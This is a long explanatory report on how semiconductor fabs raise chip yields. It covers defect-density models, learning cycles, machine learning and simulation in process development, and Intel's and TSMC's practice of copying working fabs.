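A phone processor covers about 1 cm². The largest AI processors use chips of about 8 cm², close to the largest area a scanner can print in one exposure. Cutting the defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm² gives a fab about 50% more good small chips from the same wafers, but about 25 times as many good large ones. The supply of AI processors therefore depends heavily on the yield ramp.

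The Poisson formula works well for small chips but underestimates the yield of large ones, according to Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a course text from the University of California, Berkeley. The reason is that defects cluster. If 100 defects fall at random on 100 chips, about 37 chips escape. If the same 100 defects all land on 20 of the chips, 80 escape. The negative binomial formula allows for this:

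**yield = (1 + chip area × defect density ÷ α)^(−α)**

The cluster parameter, α, is low when defects cluster strongly. With α = 1, the 8 cm² chip has a yield of 20% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 56% at 0.1. As α grows, the result approaches the Poisson yield. Engineers who lack the data to estimate α often use Murphy's formula, which assumes moderate clustering and gives yields of 6% and 47% at the same two densities. The choice of formula matters most early in the ramp, when the Poisson formula implies that hardly any large chips work. Designers of large processors include spare blocks and switch off faulty ones, so they can sell some chips that all these formulas count as failures.

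### Where the losses come from

Some defects are random, such as a particle that falls across two wires and joins them. Others are systematic, meaning they recur in the same place or under the same conditions. In 2002 and 2003, Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five chipmakers and found that the main systematic loss was at the edge of the wafer, where films are hard to keep even. Scanners also failed to print some patterns where the wafer's surface wasn't level.

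Even a process that has worked well can drift. A tool may start shedding particles, or its settings may slowly move out of range. Kiel University's *Yield Development* notes that yields sometimes collapse for no recognisable reason. Leachman describes several cases caused by a seemingly harmless change to the water supply, a solvent or a cleaning step.

Some faults appear only when a fab runs many wafers. A fault that strikes one wafer in 1,000 will occur about once every two months on a development line that starts 500 wafers a month, which is too rare to study. It will occur about 20 times a month in a fab that starts 20,000. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) says that a production fab may run ten times as many wafers as a development fab, which can force engineers to revise how they calibrate and maintain the tools.

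Experts disagree about which yield losses matter most. Andrzej Strojwas of PDF Solutions, which sells yield-analysis software, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Systematic Yield Issues Now Top Priority At Advanced Nodes* that at older nodes, random defects were the only yield problem left by the time volume production started. But systematic losses already exceeded random ones in eight of the 11 products that Leachman and Berglund analysed, all from nodes between 130 and 350 nanometres. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because Leachman and Berglund counted sudden bursts of particles as systematic. The distinction matters because engineers can usually trace a systematic loss to a cause and remove it, while reducing random defects means making the whole process cleaner.

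### One learning cycle

A learning cycle starts when engineers test every chip on the finished wafers and map the failures. A ring of dead chips near the edge suggests an uneven film, and a pattern that repeats with every exposure suggests a fault in the mask or scanner. The engineers then search the fab's records for something the bad wafers have in common, such as the same process chamber or an unusually long wait between two steps.

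To confirm the cause, engineers strip a failed chip layer by layer and look for the fault under a microscope. This can take several weeks, according to Semiconductor Digest. They then choose a change, apply it to some wafers but not others, and compare the yields once both groups are finished.

Some learning cycles have to follow one another, mainly because large faults hide smaller ones. If a bad etch disconnects most of the transistors on a chip, engineers can't tell whether the wiring above them would have worked. Leachman and Berglund found that many yield losses had been present from the start but became visible only after engineers had removed bigger ones.

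Ordinary variation between wafers can also hide a real improvement. Bohn's *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995) used yield data from five plants to simulate the same experiment in each. In all but one, engineers would have had more than a 20% chance of missing a 3% gain in yield. Running more wafers reduces that chance but is expensive. By the rule for matching tools, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 64 wafers in each group if yields normally vary by 6 percentage points from wafer to wafer.

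### Six cycles in a row

In this illustration, a fab needs to cut its defect density from 0.5 to 0.1 per cm², and its learning cycles don't overlap. Each cycle takes 110 days (96 for the wafers to pass through the fab and 14 for analysis) and removes 25% of the remaining defects. The density is 0.119 after five cycles (0.5 × 0.75^5) and 0.089 after six, so the ramp takes 6 × 110 = 660 days, or almost 22 months.

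| Change to the illustration | Cycles | Days per cycle | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 110 | 660 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 96 | 576 |
| Wafers take 48 days, as hot lots | 6 | 62 | 372 |
| Each cycle removes 50% of defects | 3 | 110 | 330 |
| Hot lots, and each cycle removes 50% | 3 | 62 | 186 |

Instant analysis would save 84 days, while choosing better changes, so that each cycle removes half the remaining defects, would save 330. An AI system that only read test results faster would therefore help much less than one that guessed the causes of defects more accurately. If noise made engineers miss one real improvement in five and repeat the trial, they would need 7.5 cycles on average instead of six, and the ramp would take 825 days.

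### Running cycles in parallel

Real fabs start new trials before earlier ones finish. If engineers start a trial every week, they get a result every week after the first few months. They can also try a fix on wafers already in the line. With 80 layers at 1.2 days each, a lot about to enter layer 70 can get a new recipe for that layer and be finished 13 days later. A change to the first layer still takes 96 days to show its effect on a finished chip.

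This helps most during the ramp. According to Leachman, faults in the transistors, which a fab makes first, dominate during development, and faults in the wiring above them become more important later. By then, more of the changes are to late steps, so their results arrive sooner.

Engineers can also do a short loop, which runs only part of the process. Three layers of wiring on an otherwise blank wafer take less than four days at the same pace, and an electrical test then shows whether any wires are broken or touching. A short loop can't show how those layers behave on top of transistors after months of heating, etching and polishing.

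A scanner can print each part of a wafer with a slightly different focus or dose of light, so a single wafer can test dozens of settings. Test patterns also help to separate the causes of failure. Semiconductor Digest's *A new paradigm for evaluating IC yield loss* describes a method that combines measurements of such patterns with a product's design to predict how much yield will be lost at each layer. Patterson (2003), in *Use of a by-wafer yield model for improved signal to noise*, sets aside part of each wafer to measure random defects. Engineers can then subtract the losses from those defects and see more clearly whether a change has fixed a systematic loss.

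In-line inspection, in which tools scan wafers between steps, can reveal a problem within hours. Engineers compare the defects found in the line with the chips that later fail to learn how often each kind of defect ruins a chip. They can then estimate the damage from new defects before the wafer is finished. But inspection tools detect particles more easily than buried or malformed structures, which biases engineers toward fixing particle problems. One company told Leachman and Berglund that it works on the problems it can see.

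Some tests still require finished wafers. A fab can test simple transistors and wires after the first metal layer, but it needs finished chips to measure a product's speed, power use and yield. It also needs them to find faults that arise from a combination of early and late steps, and to check that a fix hasn't caused a new problem elsewhere.

If engineers could see every fault from the start and none of the fixes interfered with one another, they could test all the fixes in a single 110-day cycle. The ramp in the illustration would therefore take between 110 and 660 days, depending mostly on how many faults are hidden behind others.

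### How quickly yields have risen

The best open data are old and come from Leachman and Berglund, who collected yields for three nodes and adjusted them to a chip area of 0.5 cm². They then counted the months from the first wafer of a product or product-like test chip at any of the companies until one of the companies had reduced its yield losses to a given level.

| Node | First wafer | Months to 50% loss | To 40% | To 30% | To 20% |
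|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | Nov 1995 | 16 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 250 nm | Apr 1997 | 22 | 24 | 45 | 61 |
| 180 nm | May 1999 | 24 | 31 | 36 | 36 |

These times include development before volume production, so they are not ramp times in the baseline's sense. Reaching a poor yield took longer with each node, although the final rise in yield became much faster at 180 nanometres.

Losses fell by an average of 4.4% a month at 350 nanometres, 4.0% at 250 and 6.5% at 180. At the 180-nanometre average, losses halve in about 10 months, though the slowest product would have needed 33 months and the fastest between five and six. In the 660-day illustration, defect density falls by 7–8% a month, close to the 180-nanometre average. The comparison is rough because the older processes had far fewer layers and their engineers could complete more trials in a month.

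Hatch and Mowery's *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998) concludes that yields improve through deliberate work to raise them, not simply because a fab makes more wafers. Appleyard and colleagues, reporting an earlier version of that analysis, say that a fab could learn faster by assigning more engineers to experiments. Moving those engineers from other work, however, slowed improvement on the fab's existing processes. AI that did some of the engineers' work would therefore relieve a shortage that has slowed fabs.

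Fabs that began with very high defect densities also struggled to catch up with those that began with low ones, especially on the most advanced processes of the time.

Experiments also compete with production for tools. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) models this trade-off mathematically. High prices early in a product's life make experimental wafers expensive, but what engineers learn early benefits all later output. For a large chip, this benefit can easily exceed the value of the lost production. For example, a fab that gives 10% of its wafers to experiments for four months loses 0.4 months of output. If the experiments cut defect density from 0.2 to 0.1 per cm² one month sooner, the yield of an 8 cm² chip is 45% instead of 20% for that month, a gain of about 1.2 months of output at the old rate.

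Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether to start early or learn quickly. *Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing* (Weber, 2002) presents a numerical model in which the speed of yield learning affects profit more than anything else, while starting the ramp earlier brings diminishing returns. Appleyard and colleagues studied eight processes that made 4-megabit memory chips and estimated that, in its first month of production, each maker received $93–112 less per chip than it would have as the first to market. Poor yields cost less than $14 a chip in any month, except for one maker whose early yields were extraordinarily low.

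The result depends on the steep fall in memory prices at the time. When AI processors are in short supply, their prices fall more slowly, but a factory owner selling them still loses a month of sales for each month of delay. Starting production with a poor yield can therefore make sense if enough of the chips work.

### Defect densities at TSMC

TSMC rarely publishes absolute defect densities, but it did for N7. AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* reports that N7 had 0.09 defects per cm² three quarters after volume production began. By the Poisson formula, that gives a yield of 91% for a 1 cm² chip and 49% for an 8 cm² one. The six-cycle illustration ends at almost exactly the same defect density, but much of TSMC's improvement had come before volume production began. AnandTech also reports that N5 had a lower defect density than N7 at the same stage.

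For newer nodes, TSMC has shown defect-density curves without absolute values. In April 2025, two quarters before N2 entered volume production, the company said that N2's defect density was lower than those of N3, N5 and N7 had been at the same stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*. But the same article describes N2's curve as starting above N5's and closely following N3's. According to a Taiwanese newspaper report relayed by TechPowerUp, N2 was level with the N5 family and ahead of N3 and N7. N2 was probably doing at least as well as N3 despite its new nanosheet transistors, but its position relative to N5 is unclear.

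TSMC attributes faster learning to high volume and a wide range of products. Different designs contain different patterns, so they expose more of a process's weak points. By July 2026, customers had completed four times as many chip designs for N2 as they had for N3 at the same stage (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm*). More wafers give engineers more evidence but don't fix problems by themselves, so TSMC's claim is consistent with Hatch and Mowery.

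A new process can be costly even when its yields are good. In July, TSMC expected the N2 ramp to reduce its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. This reduction is a poor measure of yield, because new tools are also expensive while a fab is running below capacity. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 is progressing faster than N2 was at the same stage.

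### New nodes and familiar ones

These TSMC curves are all for new nodes. A new fab running a familiar process should need fewer cycles, because engineers already know most of the systematic faults and how to fix them. They still have to deal with particles and drift in the new fab's tools.

Memory makers' experience supports this. Appleyard and colleagues found that companies did most of their critical problem-solving on the first chip of each generation, and that later, smaller versions had fewer problems. One company in their study tried a process with about 90% new steps, compared with its usual 50–55%, and finished development roughly a year late. Its development fab had only one of some critical tools, so trials had to queue. A more successful company kept at least 70% of its steps from one process to the next.

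If a fab using a known process started at 0.15 defects per cm² instead of 0.5, and each learning cycle cut defect density by 25%, it would reach 0.1 in two cycles. That would take 220 days even if the cycles didn't overlap, well within the baseline's 12-month ramp. Delivering and installing the remaining tools could then take longer than fixing the yield.

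## Machine learning and simulation in place of trial wafers

A leading-edge trial wafer takes three to four months to reach its final test, so a fab that needed fewer trials could finish its ramp much sooner. Chipmakers use machine learning and simulation to analyse test results, predict measurements, choose experiments and try changes on simulated wafers. Faster analysis saves little time because the wafers still take months to make. Better experiments and good simulations could save whole learning cycles, but nearly all the published evidence for this comes from simulated processes.

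### Analysing results faster

Inspection tools find far more defects than engineers have time to look at, so fabs use image classifiers to sort them into types, such as scratches, particles and wires that touch. Once trained on images that experts have labelled, a classifier can label a new image in a fraction of a second. A sudden rise in one type of defect often suggests a problem with a particular tool.

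Finding the step that caused a fault is harder when a lot goes through more steps. At nodes of 40 nanometres and above, a lot typically went through 200–500 steps, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*. At 16 nanometres and below, it may go through 1,000–2,000, and the complete record for one lot can reach 300–800 gigabytes. Fabs used to keep only samples or summaries of this data. The paper describes a system that uses machine learning and a language model to search the full record.

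Such a wide search also turns up coincidences. If software checks 1,500 steps for a link with low yield, and each harmless step has a 5% chance of showing one by accident, it will produce about 75 false leads. A stricter threshold removes most of them, but also some real causes. Engineers therefore usually have to confirm a suspected cause on new wafers.

Ji Tae-kwon, head of the Korean software company SemiAI, says its program can find the cause of a defect within hours, according to 이 (2026), in *반도체 제조 공정에 AI 적용… 불량 원인 몇 시간이면 찾죠" [C리즈]*. SemiAI sells the program, and the claim covers only analysis, which is a small part of each learning cycle. Samsung and SK hynix, the two large Korean memory makers, are buying new inspection equipment for their analysis laboratories, as 권 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 반도체 수율 확보 총력…'분석실' 대거 업그레이드*. This suggests that they are short of defect data as well as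 ways to analyse it.

### Predicting measurements from sensors

Measuring a wafer takes time, so fabs measure only a sample. Virtual metrology estimates the rest. Engineers train a model on wafers that have both tool-sensor readings, such as gas flows and temperatures, and real measurements. For the unmeasured wafers, the model estimates the film thickness, line width or etch depth from the sensor readings alone. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) gives the cost and slowness of real measurements as the main reason for the method.

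If a fault affects one wafer in a lot of 25 and the fab measures two, it has an 8% chance of measuring the bad one. Virtual metrology covers all 25 and could reveal the fault the same day, if the fault affects the sensor readings.

Virtual metrology models lose accuracy as tools drift, because the same readings no longer correspond to the same result. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) also mentions that real measurements to train on are scarce and that it is difficult to use one model on several tools. A new fab has the least data and changes its process most often, so virtual metrology is likely to be weakest early in the ramp, when engineers need it most.

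### Choosing the next experiment

A recipe is the group of settings for one process step. With 11 settings and ten possible values for each, there are 100 billion recipes, of which engineers can afford to test perhaps a hundred. Bayesian optimisation is a method for choosing them. From the trials so far, it builds a statistical model that gives a predicted result and an uncertainty for every untested recipe. One common rule is to try the recipe with the lowest score:

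**score = predicted distance from the target − k × uncertainty**

The constant k sets how much weight the search gives to uncertainty. Suppose recipe A has a predicted distance of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and recipe B has 12 with an uncertainty of 4. If k is 0, the algorithm tries A because it has the lower score. If k is 1, the scores are 9 and 8, so the algorithm tries B, which might turn out much better than predicted. It then updates the model with the result and chooses again.

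### The Lam Research experiment

In the best-known test of this method, from March 2023, engineers and algorithms competed to design the same process. Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) at Lam Research, a US maker of etching and deposition tools, described the test in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*.

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. Players chose 11 settings for each recipe, including pressure, power, gas flows and wafer temperature. A simulator then returned a picture of the hole in cross-section and six measurements, which covered the hole's depth and width, the speed of the etch and how much of the mask remained. A winning recipe had to meet targets for all six measurements, and only about one random recipe in 35,000 did.

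Each recipe cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and its measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the tool. The player who reached the target at the lowest total cost won.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years' experience and three with less than one. They tried four recipes per batch on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings at a time. All made quick progress at first, then struggled to meet every target at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress.

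The three algorithms, all forms of Bayesian optimisation, started with no knowledge of etching. Each made 100 attempts, beginning with 32 random recipes and then trying one recipe at a time.

In a mixed strategy, the best engineer began the work and an algorithm finished it. The engineer gave the algorithm the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. The researchers tested five handover points.

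| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | Cheaper than the engineer in 13 of 300 attempts |
| Mixed, earliest handover | Cheaper in 20–43% of attempts, depending on the algorithm |
| Mixed, best handover and algorithm | Median of $52,000 |

The researchers let one algorithm continue alone until it succeeded, which cost $739,000. In the mixed strategy, an engineer who handed over too early gave the algorithm too little guidance, and one who handed over too late spent money on fine-tuning that the algorithm did better. The engineer's narrower ranges alone made a random recipe about 90 times as likely to succeed.

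The mixed strategy halved the cost but may have saved little time. The best engineer's $105,000 paid for 84 recipes in 21 batches. When an algorithm tries one recipe per batch, each batch costs $2,000 and needs a full round of etching and measuring. If the engineer spent $20,000 on four batches before handing over to the algorithm, the remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 more. That makes 20 batches, one fewer than the engineer needed alone.

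The experiment covered one step out of hundreds, involved a small sample of engineers and used no real wafers. An abstract for a later talk on the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the simulator as "not precisely predictive". The researchers expected algorithms to do especially well when a process only needs retuning, for example when engineers transfer it to another tool. They didn't test this prediction, but it may be the most encouraging part of the study for a new fab.

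### Progress since 2023

Newer algorithms can be trained before the trials begin. Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, report that their program met the same etching targets in five trials, compared with at least 20 for Lam's mixed strategy and 84 for the senior engineer in the 2023 study. The comparison favors the new program because the researchers had already trained it on a model of the process learned from data, and the five trials don't include that data. Their trials, like those in the 2023 study, were simulated.

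Language models can supply some of the knowledge that the 2023 algorithms lacked. In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent, a language model that can use software tools, on correcting lithography masks. Light spreads at the edges of a mask's features, so the shapes on the mask must differ from those the fab wants on the wafer. Engineers write the rules for these corrections, which sometimes run to tens of thousands of lines, and a fix in one place can cause an error in another.

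With ten simulated trials per layout, the agent reduced the average worst error from 18.3 to 5.4 nanometres on one layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 on another. Bayesian optimisation reached only 17.9 and 21.8, partly because it could adjust existing settings but not write new rules. A simpler agent did little better, with 17.3 and 19.6. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the tools around the language model, including layout analysis and a record of lessons from earlier trials. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) describes similar tests on atomic layer deposition in a simulated reactor.

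The best result on real wafers comes from the end of the production line, where a laser cuts wafers into chips. Experts often take two to four weeks to find the laser settings for a new product. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Leeftink, Doll and colleagues from Radboud University and the toolmaker ASMPT used Bayesian optimisation to tune the laser, with technicians running the trials that the algorithm chose. The algorithm adjusted 11 settings across three passes of the laser. It used microscope measurements to find promising settings before moving on to slow, destructive strength tests.

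On product wafers, the algorithm's recipe cut 34% faster than the experts' recipe and produced chips that were just as strong. That figure doesn't show how many trials the algorithm saved. Dicing is also an easy case for quick learning because engineers can inspect a cut straight away, whereas the effect of an early etch on yield may take months to appear.

### Simulated wafers

Simulation could replace some trials. Hargrove, Wen and colleagues at Coventor, a Lam subsidiary, present it as an alternative to the usual practice of "build, test, and wait". A physics-based simulator starts with a three-dimensional model of a small piece of the wafer and calculates how each step adds or removes material. The simulator in Lam's competition took less than ten minutes per recipe, so one computer could try 1,000 recipes in a week.

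A learned simulator is a neural network trained on the results of a physics-based simulator or on real measurements. It is much faster but less reliable under conditions unlike those in its training data. SK hynix has built one that predicts the shape an etch will leave, according to *SK하이닉스, 반도체 공정 분석 30배 가속한 비결은 엔비디아 AI* (박, 2026). The company hopes to make fewer trial wafers as a result. Its etches have at least five stages, so ten options per stage would give at least 100,000 combinations. Kim Jung-hwan, who leads the team, said that new tools and materials arrive with each year's products, so a model doesn't stay accurate for long.

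A digital twin of a process links its simulated steps. Semiconductor Engineering's *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins* describes Lam's twin of a complete process for gate-all-around transistors, the family that includes TSMC's nanosheets. Engineers defined more than ten types of transistor failure and varied the process around its starting settings. Software then searched for targets that would reduce all the failures at once. The share of simulated structures that passed rose from 1.6% to 87.2%.

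Lam had calibrated the twin with measurements from real wafers, but the 87.2% is still a simulated prediction that a fab could test. The prediction leaves out any kind of failure that the engineers didn't define. The starting point of 1.6% also left unusually large room for improvement.

### Faster computing at Samsung and SK hynix

The largest published gains from chipmakers are in computing speed. Nvidia (2025) says that moving Samsung's mask-correction software to its graphics processors made it 20 times as fast. A year later, Nvidia and the software company Siemens reported a speed-up of up to 12 times for similar work, according to 이 (2026), in *[세미콘 웨스트 2026]엔비디아·지멘스, 차세대 AI 칩 노광 연산 최대 12배 가속*. SK hynix measured a speed-up of more than 30 times over a conventional processor running 32 threads when simulating heat and mechanical strain across a whole chip.

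If correcting a set of masks took 14 days, a 20-fold speed-up would cut this to under a day. That would help whenever a chip needs new masks, but many process changes reuse existing masks. Wafers would also still take just as long to pass through the fab.

Samsung and SK hynix are also building digital twins of entire fabs. Samsung wants to shorten the time from design to operation, and SK hynix's goals include a faster production ramp, according to a second announcement by Nvidia (2025). Neither announcement gives a measured effect on yield or ramp time.

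AI agents may also take over running simulations. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Showcases AI-Driven Semiconductor Engineering Research and Collaboration with NVIDIA* describes an agent that Nvidia presented at a Seoul event in November 2026. The agent turns an engineer's goal into simulation inputs, runs either a quick learned model or a slower numerical one, and chooses what to try next.

| Application | Tested on | Published gain |
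|---|---|---|
| Etch design, Lam | One simulated step | Half the cost |
| Mask correction by an agent | Simulated layouts | Worst error down by 71% on one layer and 29% on the other |
| Full-process twin, Lam | Simulated transistors | Pass rate up from 1.6% to 87.2% |
| Mask-correction software, Samsung | Computing time | 20 times as fast |
| Laser dicing | Real product wafers | Cutting 34% faster |

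### What a simulation leaves out

The main objection to replacing wafers with simulation is that a fab has too many ways to go wrong. A process with 1,000 steps has almost 500,000 pairs of steps, and the steps in any pair might interact. For example, a slightly rounded edge left by step 50 might cause a gap in the metal at step 350. A simulator can predict such a fault only if its model of both steps includes the details that cause it.

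Some causes are also missing from the data. If a new batch of solvent contains a trace of metal that no sensor measures, neither a simulator nor a search of the fab's records can identify the metal. Other faults are so rare that they appear only when the fab runs thousands of wafers a month.

These are good reasons to doubt that a fab could qualify a process or complete a ramp without real wafers, but much weaker reasons to doubt that it could use fewer.

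### Learning more from each wafer

A model can often be wrong and still be useful for deciding which changes to test. Suppose that one in ten of the changes engineers propose would improve yield. A simulator correctly predicts an improvement for 80% of the good changes but wrongly predicts one for 20% of the bad ones. Out of 100 proposals, it picks out eight good changes and 18 bad ones. If the fab tests only those 26, about 31% of its trials succeed instead of 10%, but it misses two of the ten good changes.

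Better predictions can also reduce the number of wafers a trial needs. Part of the variation in yield between wafers comes from steps that the trial doesn't change. If sensor data explained half of the variance, engineers could subtract that part, and a comparison that needed 64 wafers in each group would need only 32. Each trial would take the same time, but the fab could run twice as many trials with the same number of wafers.

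Simulation can begin before a new fab has any tools, so engineers could discard bad recipes during construction and need fewer learning cycles later.

The benefit would probably shrink as the ramp continued. Engineers would first fix the faults that the model predicts well, so the remaining faults would increasingly be ones it can't predict. A simulator might therefore save several early cycles but few of the last ones.

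### Evidence of fewer cycles

To show that a model saves learning cycles, a fab would have to count the full-process lots and short loops it ran between its first wafers and a given defect density, with and without the model. Reaching that density in fewer months wouldn't be enough, because the fab might have run more trials at once, hired more engineers or rushed its lots.

The most convincing test would assign yield problems at random to engineers with and without the model. Suppose a problem normally takes four trials to solve, with a standard deviation of two. Under the rule engineers use to match tools, each group would need 16 problems to detect a fall from four trials to two, or 64 to detect a fall to three.

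The engineers should also record the model's predictions before the wafers are finished, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the results. They should count the trials needed to calibrate the model too. A model that saves 10 trials but takes 12 to calibrate saves nothing on the first product, though it might on the second.

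## Copying a working factory

A company that already has a working fab can avoid many trials by copying it. Intel made this a rule in the 1990s, and TSMC now spreads each new process across several sites. Copying might cut the 48-month baseline by up to seven months, with nearly all of the time saved after the tools are installed.

### Why Intel began copying

Technology transfer means moving a process from the line where engineers developed it to a fab that will run it in volume. Chipmakers used to treat a transfer as a chance to make improvements. The new fab might buy the latest tools, and its engineers would change recipes to suit their own methods. This worked while processes were simple enough for a few experts to trace any fault.

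By Intel's 1-micrometre node, in the late 1980s, each new fab was repeating much of the previous one's learning. At the next node, a reliability problem delayed a new fab by three months, and its yields took about a year to match those of the development line. The causes could be as small as a cooling hose of the wrong length, which in one case had a disastrous effect on the process. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting Intel's output during such transfers.

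Intel introduced a method called Copy Exactly around 1991. It requires engineers to copy everything in a working factory that might affect the process, unless copying it is physically impossible or a change would bring an overwhelming advantage.

### What engineers copy and how they check it

The copy includes tool models, software versions, settings and maintenance procedures, and even the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it. Removing a bend from a vacuum line, even as an improvement, would make the pressure in the chamber settle slightly faster than in the original. Both sites work from the same documents, and engineers from each inspect the other's line. According to WikiChip, suppliers can't modify a part once Intel has approved it.

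Engineers test the match at four levels:

1. They measure what reaches the wafer, such as gas flows, temperatures, pressures and electrical power.
2. They compare the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film.
3. They compare groups of steps, using test structures such as long, winding metal wires.
4. They compare finished chips.

Each level has to pass a statistical test before engineers move on to the next. If it fails, they have to find the cause and can't compensate by adjusting another setting. For example, an etcher that runs slightly hot might cut too deep. A shorter etch would correct the depth but could leave the hole's walls at the wrong angle, and engineers might not measure the angle.

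Engineers at any site can still propose improvements, but no fab can change the process alone. If a change board approves a proposal, the development line and all the production fabs adopt it within a week or on an agreed schedule.

Copying also makes faults easier to trace. When one of Intel's new fabs had a subtle problem with its metal wires, engineers had only two suspicious differences from the original to investigate. Within a week they found the cause, a typing error in a recipe. With 20 differences, they might have had to consider 190 pairs that could interact.

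### Intel's results

*The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2004) reproduces yield curves that Intel published from before and after it adopted Copy Exactly. At 1 micrometre, the first production fab roughly matched the development line at the start but fell behind near the end of the second year. The second and third fabs made more changes and needed months of extra work to catch up. At 0.5 micrometres, under Copy Exactly, two new fabs matched the development line's yields from the start, and all three then improved together. By the 0.25-micrometre node, Intel described equal yields from the first trial wafer as routine.

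The curves are good evidence that Intel's transfers improved, but they don't isolate the effect of copying. Intel was comparing different nodes, and its tools and experience with transfers also changed between them. The results come from Intel's own staff, and the method is now more than 30 years old.

Intel was still using Copy Exactly in 2023, when it brought its Intel 4 process from Oregon to a new fab in Ireland, according to 3DTested's *Intel Brings High-Volume EUV to Europe* (2023). For the newer 18A process, Intel (2025) again planned to start volume production in Oregon while its Arizona fab prepared to follow. The announcement doesn't mention Copy Exactly, so it is unclear how strictly Intel applies it today.

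### How TSMC spreads a node

TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan, close to its researchers, and builds fabs for it abroad later. According to TSMC's annual report for 2025, a central research organisation develops new nodes, while teams at individual fabs improve the manufacturing process. One computerised manufacturing system covers all of TSMC's fabs worldwide.

TSMC is copying much sooner than usual with N2. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC was ramping N2 at two phases in Hsinchu and one in Kaohsiung, with two more Kaohsiung phases to follow by the end of 2026. TSMC expected N2's first-year capacity to be 45% higher than that of the first version of N3. If reports of about 60,000 wafers a month for N3 are right, N2 would reach close to 90,000. TSMC plans to expand combined capacity for N2 and its variant A16 by 70% a year through 2028, which would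 bring it to about 260,000 wafers a month.

TSMC's Hsinchu and Kaohsiung sites are about 250 kilometres apart, and only Hsinchu is next to the research centre. Yet TSMC began making N2 chips in volume at Kaohsiung, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. Kaohsiung started installing tools eight months after Hsinchu and reached volume production about 12 months later, so Hsinchu must have taken at least 20 months. Engineers probably spent some of Hsinchu's extra time finishing the process, which Kaohsiung could then copy.

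TSMC says that its transfer of N2 was 20% faster than that of N3 because its researchers and fabs worked together more closely, but it hasn't disclosed how long either transfer took. Tom's Hardware suggests that TSMC's system resembles Copy Exactly, but this is a guess because TSMC has published few details.

Running five phases at once protects customers if an accident stops one of them, and each phase adds data about defects. But because the fabs are identical, a bad recipe change that passes its tests could reach every site before the first affected wafers are finished.

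### Yields in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab is a good test of copying over a long distance, because it runs a process that was already mature in Taiwan. In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, who headed the company's US business, told a webinar that the fab's early yields were about 4 percentage points higher than those at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) cites a webinar participant as its source for the remark.

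How much a 4-point difference matters depends on the starting yield, which Cassidy apparently didn't give. By the Poisson formula, raising the yield of a 1 cm² chip from 80% to 84% requires 22% fewer defects, while going from 90% to 94% requires 41% fewer. It is also unclear which Taiwanese fabs he meant and whether they were making the same chips. Arizona also had newer tools and was making few wafers. The figure is reasonable evidence that a distant copy can match the original, but weak evidence that Arizona is better.

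Despite its good yields, the fab took about 23 months to go from the ceremony for its first tools to volume production. C.C. Wei said that it began making engineering wafers, which are for testing the process, in April 2024, according to Silicon UK's *TSMC Arizona Chip Plant Yields 4 Percent Higher Than Taiwan*. That was 16 months after the ceremony and about seven months before volume production, so most of the time passed before TSMC could run the copied process at all.

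### When freezing the process pays

Copying has a price, because a fab that can't change its process also can't improve it. Terwiesch and Xu model this trade-off for a single factory. In their model, knowledge means how well the factory can carry out its current recipe:

**knowledge = starting knowledge + a × learning effort so far − b × process change so far**

Here *a* measures how easy the process is to learn, and *b* measures how much each change disrupts it. Knowledge raises yield. Process changes lower the cost of making each chip, whether or not it works, but they also make some existing knowledge out of date. The paper compares this to learning the piano, where someone who moves on to a harder piece plays badly at first.

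The cost of a good chip is the cost of making a chip divided by the yield. If a chip costs $100 to make and the yield is 50%, each good chip costs $200. A change that cuts the manufacturing cost to $90 but lowers the yield to 40% raises the cost of a good chip to $225. Once the yield has reached 90%, the same loss of knowledge lowers it less, because yield levels off as knowledge grows. If the yield falls only to 87%, the change cuts the cost of a good chip from $111 to $103 even before the yield recovers.

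The model sets the factory's output, its learning effort and how fast it makes changes so as to maximize profit over the product's life. When the factory starts with little knowledge, the best plan is to change nothing at first, work on yield and make changes later. This can be true even if the changes themselves cost nothing.

| Condition | Favours freezing at first | Favours earlier change |
|---|---|---|
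| Starting knowledge | Low | High |
| Learning | Difficult | Easy |
| Effect of small changes on yield | Large | Small |
| Product life | Short | Long |
| Growth in demand | Steep | Gradual |

The model assumes that effort always produces the expected result and that knowledge has no value after the product's life ends. The numbers in its examples are illustrative, so it can't predict how many months a real fab should wait. According to the paper, a company with several factories would have further reasons to copy. The Intel Foundation partly funded the work.

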